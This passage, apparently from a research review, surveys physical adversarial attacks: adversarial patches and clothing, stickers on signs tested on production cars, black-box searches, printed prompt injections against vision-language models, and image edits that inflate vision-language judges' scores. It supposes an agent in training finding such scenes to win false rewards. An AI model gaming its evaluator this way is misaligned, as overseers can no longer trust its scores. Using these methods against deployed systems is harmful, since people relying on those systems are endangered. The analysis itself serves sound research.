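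Lu and colleagues were right about the patterns they tested, but averaging over viewpoints overcame the obstacle they identified, at least when the attacker has the detector's weights.

### Patches for people

People vary in appearance more than stop signs do, because they differ in clothing, build and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. They optimized it over photographs of many pedestrians, randomly changing the patch's size and brightness, adding noise, and rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way.

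On test photographs with the patch pasted in, YOLO v2 detected 26% of the people it had detected in the unaltered photographs. With a square of random noise instead, it detected 87%, so most of the drop was due to the patch's pattern. The evidence that the patch works when printed is much weaker. The researchers filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked well, but gave no success rate and no measured distances or angles. The patch had to stay near the middle of the body, where the program had placed it during optimization.

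In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the patch of Thys and colleagues on a T-shirt and found that it had a success rate of only 18%. To model how cloth wrinkles, they printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed someone moving in it and recorded how the corners of the squares shifted between frames. They then used a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, to deform candidate patterns in the same way. The resulting shirt had a success rate against YOLO v2 of 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical ones.

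*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that patch-based clothing can become much less effective when the camera's angle changes. The researchers instead covered whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses with an adversarial texture, and report that these clothes hid their wearers from several directions. The figures for the hand-held patch and the T-shirt are for YOLO v2, a detector from 2016, and are weak evidence of how well the attacks work on current detectors.

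### Four production cars

These tests all ran public detectors on their own, outside any finished product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models without saying which four they tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

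The team chose hiding attacks, which aim to keep a system from detecting a real sign. It rebuilt the three published methods that had already hidden physical signs from models they were not designed for. These were RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Because the cars' software is secret, the team computed the stickers on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on transfer, the tendency of a pattern designed for one model to fool another.

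The cars drove on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each one approached the sign at 5 miles an hour from about 50 metres away, three times for every combination of car, sign, method and public detector. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before reaching a stop sign and after passing a speed-limit sign. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly.

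| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Sign still in memory after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and 2 succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between models. RP2 succeeded only with stickers computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only with stickers computed on YOLO v5. FTE failed in every combination, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial car.

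Three runs are not many, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure is based on treating one model as representative of everything its brand sold, and it includes the fifth brand, which they did not test. The low speed also favoured the cars by giving the software more time to find the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour.

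### When a single detection is enough

To investigate the low success rate, Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign with its location and kept it until they had passed that location, a design the team calls spatial memorization.

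A system's memory of signs it has detected makes hiding a sign harder, because the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the system could register it. The same memory makes it easier to make a false sign appear, since the system only has to register it once.

Suppose the system gets 20 independent chances to register a sign. A hiding attack must succeed at all of them, so one that succeeds at each with a probability of 90% succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so one that succeeds at each chance with a probability of 10% succeeds overall with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Yet the hiding attack would look nine times as effective on a frame-by-frame score. To succeed overall half the time, the hiding attack would need a 96.6% success rate at each chance, and the appearing attack 3.4%.

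Real frames are not independent, because successive frames show nearly the same view. An attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If each attack either worked in all 20 frames or failed in all of them, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real success rates should fall between these figures and those for independent frames, so the calculation shows only whether memory raises or lowers each rate.

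Wang and colleagues build the same reasoning into a formula. A car travelling at speed *v* that can detect a sign from a distance *d* has about *m = d/(vt)* chances, where *t* is the time the system needs to register a sign. Let *fᵢ* be the share of frames in which an attack hides a real sign during chance *i*, and *aᵢ* the share in which it produces a false one. Then:

*hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ*

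*appearing = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ)*

The formula for hiding is a product, so a low success rate on one stretch of road can make the whole result low. Wang and colleagues tested RP2 on the detector it was computed for, and it hid a printed stop sign in every frame from 25–30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5–10 metres. It averaged 56.8% over all distances, but the formula gives 6.6%. For SIB, which has a hiding and an appearing version, hiding worked in about three times as many frames as appearing, yet the formula gives 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. An attack that turns one sign into another is harder to assess this way, because the outcome depends on whether a later detection replaces an earlier one.

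The team calculated these system-level percentages with the formula rather than measuring them on the cars, where it tested no appearing attack. The percentages also depend heavily on *t*, and the experiment showed only that one second is long enough. Over 30 metres at 30 miles an hour, a system that needs a full second gets about two chances to detect an object, while one that needs a tenth of a second gets about 22. If a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working each time, independently, it would succeed 79% of the time against the slower system and 9% of the time against the faster one. Wang and colleagues average over values of *t* from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, and over three driving speeds.

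Memory also can't explain all the attacks' failures on the rooftop. All six attacks failed against C1, which no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds, and the only car that any attack fooled was one with a memory. Poor transfer from the public detectors is the simpler explanation for the failures against C1.

Some modest older results look more serious against a system that stores a sign after one brief detection. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues called their appearing attack preliminary because stickers on an office wall and a cupboard produced false stop signs in only 25–79% of frames, depending on the video. That might be enough to fool such a system.

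The same arithmetic applies to any evaluator that checks a scene repeatedly. An adversarial T-shirt has to keep working against an alarm that goes off at the first detected person, just as a sticker has to keep working against a car with memory. If the shirt's 57% success rate applied separately to five independent chances, the wearer would get past all five about 6% of the time. For a robot in training, a single misleading view is enough if the scoring rule gives the reward for one frame that looks like success, but the view has to last if the rule requires 20 such frames in a row.

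### What lowers the success rate

Some of the largest drops in success occur when an attack is transferred to a model unknown to the attacker. Outdoors, the two stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 18.9%. Chen and colleagues tested the 15 indoor photographs of one of their signs on seven other detectors, and six of the detectors found a stop sign in every photograph. The three methods that Wang and colleagues rebuilt hid the sign from six more recent research detectors in 39.1% of frames on average. Their formula reduces this figure to 12.6% for a system with memory.

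*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) concerns patches meant to work across different detectors. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places patches along the edges of signs, examines transfer among four recognition networks, and includes printed samples photographed from several distances and angles. Success on those samples means fooling a recognition network, and results of that kind mostly failed to carry over to the four cars.

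The effect of distance varies between attacks. Fine patterns blur as the sign gets smaller in the picture, as Lu and colleagues found with most of their signs, but the RP2 attack worked best from far away and worst from 5–10 metres. An attacker can design a pattern for a range of distances, although one that works at every point on the approach is much harder to make than one that works on average.

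Print quality and viewing conditions also affect these attacks. In the drive-by test by Lu and colleagues, the detector had to be closer to find printed signs than real ones, even when the print showed an unaltered sign, because the prints were smaller, blurrier and less reflective. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that in poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, the camera recorded only a sign's shape, general colour and lettering. It lost the details of their pattern, so the detector found the sign. To solve this, they suggested adding attachments that change the sign's outline.

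Tracking links detections across frames, so it can keep following an object that the detector misses for a few frames. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks on a car's perception harder, but that carefully designed examples still succeed.

A second source of information can help when it does not share the camera's weakness. A map that records a stop sign would counter a hiding attack, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, still registers a person in a patterned shirt. The cars on the rooftop could not use a map to find the signs, because the team had put them up only for the test. Wang and colleagues found 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and the official websites and manuals for 12 of them mention only a camera for this feature.

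### From a wrong output to harm

Even the two successful attacks on C2 showed only that a stop sign was missing from the car's display. A driver who sees the sign can still stop. Such an attack causes harm only if the missed detection also changes what the car or the driver does, and nothing corrects the mistake in time.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether using stickers to hide a stop sign from a car's detector adds much danger. Someone who wants a car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and wind can also blow signs over. Designers therefore have to build cars that stay safe when a sign is missing or the detector overlooks it. This is a strong objection to assuming that a hidden sign will cause an accident. Stickers would give an attacker an advantage mainly if people took longer to remove them than a bag.

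The evidence is less reassuring about false objects, since a car that copes well with a missing sign may still react to a fake one. A survey by Wei and colleagues describes experiments in which markings on the road created a false lane for Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer. The car followed the false lane into oncoming traffic.

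## Can a fooling scene be found without access to the model?

Wang and colleagues could use public detectors to compute their stickers for the four production cars, but an agent in training usually receives only a score from the evaluator. It has no weights for calculating a gradient and no public copy to practise on. The turtle, the eyeglass frames and the adversarial T-shirt were all optimized using gradients, so they are weak evidence of what such an agent could find.

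Someone without the model's weights can find a scene that fools a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the real one, or run a black-box search on the real model. Each scene shown to the model during a search is called a query.

### Patterns borrowed from another model

Transfer happens when two models make the same mistakes. Models trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar cues, so a pattern that exaggerates a shared cue can mislead both. But gradient methods also exploit quirks of a single network, and training on several networks, as Brown and colleagues did, does not always solve this. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) note in *PatchAttack* that patches trained on four networks did not reliably fool a fifth when they covered less than 10% of the picture.

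*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) compared two attacks on three face-recognition models: patterns transferred from a model the attacker could inspect, and an ordinary sticker positioned using hundreds of queries to the target model. The transferred patterns prevented recognition of 10–29% of faces when used on hats and 10–21% when used on glasses. The sticker prevented recognition of 64–76%. The comparison favours the sticker because the transferred patterns were made without querying the target.

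A person can deliberately attack a substitute model, but an agent that learns only from its reward does not, so transfer matters mainly when an engineer uses a second model to check the agent's successes. If both models make the same mistake, the false success passes the check.

### Why the number of variables matters

A searcher who can't calculate the gradient can estimate it by querying the model twice for each variable, once with the variable raised slightly and once with it lowered slightly. The difference between the two scores shows which direction helps. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full estimate would take 536,406 queries, and an optimization needs many such estimates. Sampling directions at random takes fewer queries, but Yang and colleagues point out that it still takes a large number.

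The search takes much less work when it covers only a few numbers, such as the position of a sticker or the angle of an object. It is also easier when the model returns a score, because the attacker can see whether the last change helped even while the verdict is still correct. A label alone gives no such guidance, since it stays the same until the attack succeeds.

### Reinforcement learning as the attacker

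Yang and colleagues trained an agent to fool a classifier by covering small squares of a picture with texture. For each square, the agent chooses five numbers: two for its position, one to pick one of 30 textures typical of a class of object, and two for the part of the texture to cut out. A program pastes the square into the picture and the classifier scores the result.

If the aim is a particular wrong label, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. If any wrong label will do, the reward is *ln(1 − y)*, where *y* is the probability of the correct one. The training algorithm raises the probability of choices that earned a high reward, and the cycle repeats. If one square doesn't fool the classifier, a new agent learns to add another.

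The table gives results for ResNet-50, a common classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The classifier labelled 72.8% of them correctly before the attack. The comparison methods place plain rectangles using either random search or reinforcement learning.

| Aim | Covering and search | Result | Area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Grey rectangles, random | 0.4% still correct | 18.05% | 10,000 |
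| Any wrong label | Coloured rectangles, learned | 0.0% still correct | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Any wrong label | Textured squares, learned | 0.3% still correct | 3.10% | 983 |
| Chosen label | Grey rectangles, random | 23.2% got the chosen label | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| Chosen label | Coloured rectangles, learned | 25.9% got the chosen label | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Chosen label | Textured squares, learned | 99.7% got the chosen label | 9.97% | 8,643 |

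The random search always used its full query allowance and kept the best result, so its query counts don't measure how many queries it needed. Plain rectangles can cause an error by hiding the evidence for the correct label, but they rarely produced a chosen wrong label, because they add little of the evidence for another label that texture supplies.

The query counts also exclude some preparation. Yang and colleagues made the textures beforehand from ImageNet's training pictures, using another classifier, VGG19. For each class, they recorded which visual features tend to occur together, grouped the results into 30 typical combinations and generated a texture for each. The target networks were also trained on ImageNet, so this attack combined queries with knowledge of a related model.

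The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find fooling pictures from scores alone. It is much weaker evidence that an agent trained for a different task would find them, because this agent could only place squares and was rewarded for causing errors. The program also pasted the squares into digital files, so the agent did not have to account for printing, cameras or changes of view.

### Moving an ordinary sticker

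Wei, Guo and Yu had to search over only the position and angle of their cartoon stickers. They kept the stickers off the eyes, mouth and other facial features, partly because covering these could interfere with the check that a living person is in front of the camera.

The search starts with 120 random placements and queries the model on each. In every round, it creates new placements by combining existing ones or trying spots right beside the best. It keeps the placements that most reduce the correct person's score, and once another person's score comes close, it also tries to raise that score. Trying neighbouring spots helps because the placements that work lie close together. When the team tested one sticker at every permitted position, the working positions formed clusters on more than 96% of the faces where the sticker could fool the model.

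On 1,000 photographs, the most effective sticker made the FaceNet model misidentify the person in 76.3% of cases, after an average of 478 queries. Two other models misidentified the person in 64.1% and 69.8% of cases, after 629 and 484 queries. Passing a face off as one particular other person was harder, and worked in 30–51% of cases even though the target was the person the model ranked second most likely. The stickers prevented a commercial face-recognition service from recognizing the face in 39–46% of photographs, after about 500 queries.

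These averages count only the successful searches. A failed search runs for all 30 rounds, which takes at least 3,600 queries, so with failures included, the attack on FaceNet took at least 1,600 queries per success. Even when the team tried every permitted position at 30 angles, success against FaceNet rose only to 79.5%, so for about a fifth of the faces, no placement of that sticker worked.

The placements held up on real faces. The team pasted stickers on people at the computed positions and filmed them turning their heads. For the nine people whose results the paper lists, FaceNet gave the wrong name in 93–98% of frames and the other two models in 82–91%. These rates cover only placements the search had already found, so they don't measure how often it finds one. When the calculation ignored the curve of the face, the rates fell to 33–60%. But the team did not need to average over viewpoints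 or correct colours, since a real sticker already has the colours it will have in the photograph.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception v3 labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly. The team then turned each object to random angles and moved it to random positions, adding nothing to the scene. For the median object, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of these pictures correctly, which Hull and colleagues cite in their survey as a 97% error rate.

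That rate overstates the effect of turning an object. The random positions also varied the distance, and the correct labels were concentrated among objects close to the camera, so many of the errors probably came from objects that looked small. The classifier's typical confidence was also lower for wrong labels (0.21) than for correct ones (0.41), so a high confidence threshold would filter out many of the errors.

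Still, the errors were varied enough to be useful to an attacker. Across the 30 objects, random poses produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 797 of them with a confidence of at least 0.7. The team then tried to get particular wrong labels, chosen from the 50 most frequent errors for each object. A random search that first looked for promising distances succeeded in 78% of trials, and following an estimated gradient succeeded in 92%. Estimating the gradient took only 18 queries per step because the program had just nine numbers to adjust.

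Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception v3 with high confidence fooled AlexNet, an older classifier. This is poor evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. Only 10.1% of its errors matched the label that Inception v3 gave.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence that models share mistakes. The researchers selected pictures of rotated objects, some in poses that EfficientNet recognized and some in poses it got wrong. EfficientNet had been the most robust of 37 networks in an earlier study. Five other vision networks then chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. They averaged 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet had recognized and 54.2% on the ones it had not. People's accuracy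 did not differ significantly between the two sets.

EfficientNet misclassified 14.5% of random poses. This is far below 97%, but the two figures come from different tests on different objects, and Ollikka and colleagues changed only the angle. Their test also included vision-language models, and the results varied widely.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
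| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Nearly half of the turned pictures were ones that had fooled EfficientNet, so the error rates don't apply to random poses. But Gemini did about as well as people, so the weakness was no longer universal by 2024.

Moving the camera can have the same effect as turning the object. *ViewFool* (2022) describes a method that builds a neural radiance field of a real object and searches it for viewpoints that mislead a classifier. Nobody can return a camera to exactly one computed position, so the method looks for a range of misleading viewpoints. These transferred well between models, and 40 classifiers did markedly worse on a collection of pictures from such viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual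 Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports training classifiers on such viewpoints to make them more robust. The training may not help with new objects. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on unusual poses, its error rate fell to 6.7% for the objects in the training set but was still 89.2% for other objects of the same classes.

In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from a single photograph and searched for changes in an object's position and angle that mislead vision-language models. They also reproduced some of the resulting scenes with real objects.

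More recent tests show that current models still have trouble with rotation, although the tests don't ask them to name a turned object. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models averaged 84.2% at detecting whether an object had turned, but 37.1% at judging its rotation against a 90-degree threshold. On the second task, guessing scores 33.3% and people scored 93.3%. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can match pictures of a scene taken from different viewpoints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but 31% of the time when the viewpoint moved by 45 degrees or more, where guessing scores 25%. With wrong options that were easier to rule out, it scored 55% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85%.

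Some weaknesses affect only one direction. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), a Claude model in its fast mode read every symbol correctly on an eye-test chart where all the symbols pointed down, and none correctly on a chart where they all pointed up. An average over all directions would hide this gap, but a search that tries each direction would find it quickly. An evaluator checking whether a robot has turned a valve far enough could misread the angle and report a false success, even if it always recognizes the valve.

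### Eight Marines and a robot

People can find fooling scenes without any program. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system meant to detect people approaching a squad. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected.

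The system detected none of the eight people, according to Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, another two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The methods exploited different weaknesses. A somersaulting Marine is still plainly a person, so the error was the model's. Two people entirely under a box look the same as an empty box in any single picture, and only the movement reveals them. All the Marines had to stay undetected for the whole approach, which is the hard case for a hiding attack.

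According to Scharre, this worked because the system had learned to recognize people walking and little else. The Marines could have guessed this from the six days of training, without seeing any scores. But this is an anecdote that one official told one author, and it doesn't include the detection rate for people who walked up normally or the number of ideas the Marines tried and abandoned. Scharre also cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023.

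### What a search costs

The published searches had different targets and different definitions of success, so their query counts are only roughly comparable. In the rows for random poses, the number of queries is one divided by the error rate.

| What the search changes | Aim | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured squares, ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 0.3% still correct | 983 |
| Textured squares, ResNet-50 | Chosen label | 99.7% | 8,643 |
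| Sticker placement, FaceNet | Any other person | 76.3% | 478, or at least 1,600 with failures |
| Sticker placement, FaceNet | Chosen person | 50.0% | 715, successes only |
| Pose, Inception v3 | Any wrong label | 97% of random poses | About 1 |
| Pose, EfficientNet | Any wrong label | 14.5% of random poses | About 7 |
| Pose, Inception v3 | Chosen frequent error | 78% | About 400 |

Better methods can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes an attack on face recognition that cut this number from thousands to dozens by searching for a patch's position and pattern together.

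For a robot, each query means rearranging something and waiting for a score. At 30 seconds per attempt, seven poses would take less than four minutes, 478 sticker placements about four hours, and 8,643 patterns three days. The estimate for patterns is too low, because each one would have to be printed and to work from more than one view. Poses are also easier for a robot to change, since a robot that handles objects already moves them and few robots have a printer.

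The sticker and texture searches need a graded score to identify which changes help, but trying poses at random works even when the model returns only "success" or "failure".

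## Do vision-language models fall for physical scenes too?

Most of the searches in the previous section targeted classifiers. Engineers who want to score a robot or an image generator now often use a vision-language model instead, because they can describe the task in plain language in the prompt. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models' scores are already widely used as reward signals for training image generators. Vision-language models share some weaknesses with older classifiers, and their ability to read text adds another.

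### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model converts short pieces of text, called tokens, into lists of numbers called vectors. In a vision-language model, a second network called a vision encoder typically divides the image into small squares and computes a vector for each. Another layer converts these vectors into the same format as the language model's token vectors, and the model processes them together with the prompt. A 448 × 448 pixel image divided into 14 × 14 pixel squares gives 32 × 32, or 1,024, vectors, although many models merge neighbouring ones to save computation.

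Many of these encoders come from CLIP, which OpenAI presented in 2021. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions to give a picture and a matching text similar vectors. To classify a picture, it computes a similarity score *z* for each candidate label and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P(label k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]*

Suppose a photograph of an apple scores 4 for "apple" and 2 for "iPod", the only two labels. "Apple" then has a probability of 88%. If a note with the word "iPod" raises the second score to 6 and leaves the first unchanged, the probability of "apple" falls to 12%. The apple is as easy to see as before, but the note adds evidence for the other label.

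In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found this weakness in CLIP and named it the typographic attack. One unit they studied responded to both pictures of piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that dollar signs on a picture of a poodle made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank, and that a handwritten note made it label an apple an iPod. The CLIP model in these tests used an older kind of encoder that does not divide the image into squares, so the weakness does not depend on that step. OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on pictures and text together.

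*SCAM* (2025) confirmed the weakness on real photographs and synthetic images, and found that larger vision-language models appear to inherit it from their encoders. Replacing one model's encoder with a more robust one did not reliably make the whole model more robust.

Unlike a written label, which can only add evidence, a written instruction can change which task the model performs. Vision-language models are trained to carry out requests in their prompts, and the tokens from a photographed sign enter the same network as the user's request, so the model may treat the sign's text as a request too.

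In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues gave each of four chat models a name and asked it to count the traffic lights in a picture that also contained a written instruction to answer something else. Two models followed the instruction when it named nobody, none did when it named someone else, and all four did when it used the model's assigned name.

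### Instructions on a paper bag

Ling and colleagues then tested printed instructions on ten 2024-generation models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They assumed an attacker who knows the system's name but can't query the system or see what its user asks.

A language model first writes about 100 candidate instructions. A program pastes each one onto a picture of an ordinary object, such as a paper bag, and inserts the object into a scene at random positions and angles. An open model then reads the text back, and the program measures the error by summing −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and one with 0.1 adds 2.3. The program selects the candidate with the lowest average error. To choose a location, it uses CLIP as a substitute for the target model and finds the accessible place to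 which CLIP gives the most weight over a series of frames.

In two simulators, the attack succeeded in 16–98% of trials, depending on the model and task. The team also tested six models on a small vehicle with a camera, which sent its pictures to a server where the model chose the next movement. The attack succeeded in 80–98% of these trials, but further tests with the vehicle showed that success depended on the view.

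| Real-world condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% | 99% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 metres away | 82% | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 5 metres away | 36% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Viewed from straight ahead | 93% | 98% | 99% | 67% |
| Viewed from 45 degrees to the side | 69% | 70% | 71% | 53% |
| Viewed from 60 degrees to the side | 12% | 31% | 9% | 3% |

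In Ling and colleagues' own figures, the attack mostly failed at 60 degrees, although they call it highly robust to changes of viewpoint. It also failed when the text was small. In the simulated city, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 92% when the object filled 13% of the picture to 8% when it filled 3%. On a grid of 1,024 squares, the object would shrink from about 133 squares to about 31, leaving few squares for each letter.

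The measure of success is also generous. An attack succeeds if the target word appears anywhere in the model's output, so an answer that merely mentions the instruction could count. The paper's example of a target word, "stop", is one of the six outputs available to the vehicle's model. The results don't show how often the models produced the target word with no text in the scene.

Other work has tested misleading text in physical surroundings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of body-worn cameras, describes CHAI, an attack that uses such text to take over the decisions of robots and similar systems. The study also warns that text in a scene can endanger people who rely on a wearable device for directions.

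### A triangle of coloured light

Attacks on these models can use light instead of words. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched for a triangle of coloured light that would make CLIP models err. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for position, one for size, three for the angles that place its corners on a circle, and three for colour. At the largest size allowed, it covers about 5% of a square picture.

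The search works much like the one for sticker placements. It tries 50 triangles per round for up to 200 rounds, or about 10,000 queries, and favours triangles that lower the probability of the correct label and spread the remaining probability over many labels. On 300 photographs, the light reduced the accuracy of four CLIP models from 93–98% to 11–36%. The comparison doesn't include a triangle of random colour and position, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the search.

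The altered pictures also lowered the scores of larger models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5's score for correct answers fell from 68% to 24%, and that of one version of BLIP-2 from 63% to 6%. But the team computed the light using the type of encoder that each larger model uses, so these results don't show that the light works against an unrelated encoder.

All these figures come from digital edits. For the physical test, the team held a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout in front of a torch and filmed objects for 5 to 7 seconds. The paper gives the share of frames fooled in each successful example, but no overall success rate. The digital edits affected OpenAI's CLIP the most and EVA-CLIP the least, but in the physical examples the attack's success rate was relatively low against CLIP and higher against EVA-CLIP.

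### Patches against small models

Computed patches can also prevent vision-language models from locating a person. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared six detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on a device such as a robot. They computed a separate patch for each model from its weights and placed it in the middle of the person. The patch's sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

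To control for the area covered, the team counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. The patches defeated the vision-language models in 9.2–57.7% of these pictures and the detectors in 18.2–78.3%. The team pasted every patch into a digital file and printed none, despite the word "physical" in the paper's title.

Much of the variation appears to come from the format of a model's answer. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B produce a special marker before they give a box, so a patch that makes this marker unlikely removes the whole box. They failed in 57.7% and 55.2% of pictures, respectively. The other three models write the coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch could rarely remove the box. They failed in only 9.2–20.1% of pictures, but nearly always by giving a well-formed box in the wrong place. If downstream software rewards a robot for moving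 its gripper to the box, a misplaced box won't raise an error that engineers can notice, as a missing box would.

The results also depended on how the prompt was worded. The same patch defeated MiniCPM-V 4.6 in 9.2% of pictures with the original prompt and in 42.7% with a reworded one. A low failure rate with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

### A patterned ball beside a robot arm

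A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks two such models, Pi0 and RDT, by placing a patterned ball with a 3-centimetre radius in the robot's workspace.

The team computed the pattern without the models' gradients. At each step, the program changed all 49,152 colour values at random, ran the robot once with that change and once with its opposite, and used the difference between the results to adjust the pattern. Two runs per step were enough however many values the pattern had. The objective gave most weight to making the task fail, and less to pushing the arm off its path and making it change direction abruptly. The program took 500 steps for each combination of model and task, all in simulation.

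The ball lowered the average success rate by 31.2–39.9 percentage points across 13 simulated tasks. On cluttered tables with varied lighting, RDT's success rate fell from 33.5% to 2.1% and Pi0's from 35.4% to 1.9%. The team then printed the ball and tested it on a real robot in five tasks.

| Model | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Fall in success | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
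| RDT | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 points | 81.4% |
| Pi0 | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 points | 82.2% |

The figures near 80% are transfer rates, meaning the drop in success on the real robot divided by the drop in simulation. When grabbing a roller, for instance, RDT's success fell by 32 points on the real robot and 39 in simulation, which gives 82%. One sentence in the paper calls these rates drops in success, but the real robots lost more than half of their successes, not four-fifths.

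The tests did not include a plain ball as a control, which matters because any extra object might confuse a robot. The team did test balls with patterns computed for only one part of the objective. The weakest of these patterns lowered RDT's success by 8.2 points in the simple simulated scenes, compared with 32.3 for the full pattern. Unless that weakest pattern helped the robot, the presence of a ball accounts for at most about a quarter of the full pattern's effect.

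### Judges that give points for words

An agent trained to earn a high score benefits only from errors that raise its score, so a ball that makes a robot fail is of no use to it. Hwang and colleagues looked for score-raising errors in vision-language judges. They generated 500 images from written instructions, altering some of the instructions so that many images would match the original poorly. Eight judges then scored how well each image matched its original instruction, from 0 to 5, before and after the researchers edited the image.

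Some edits added the full instruction, a keyword from it, or the words "Reference Image" as text. Others drew boxes around objects, added a black border, changed the brightness or contrast, or applied a beauty filter to faces. None of the edits made an image match its instruction better. In the table, each score is the mean over the groups of 100 images, and the box column excludes the outdoor scenes because they had no objects to mark.

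| Judge | Original mean score | Change with instruction written on image | Change with "Reference Image" | Change with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.08 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 | −0.04 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | +0.27 | −0.02 | +0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.21 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.82 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
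| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.64 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
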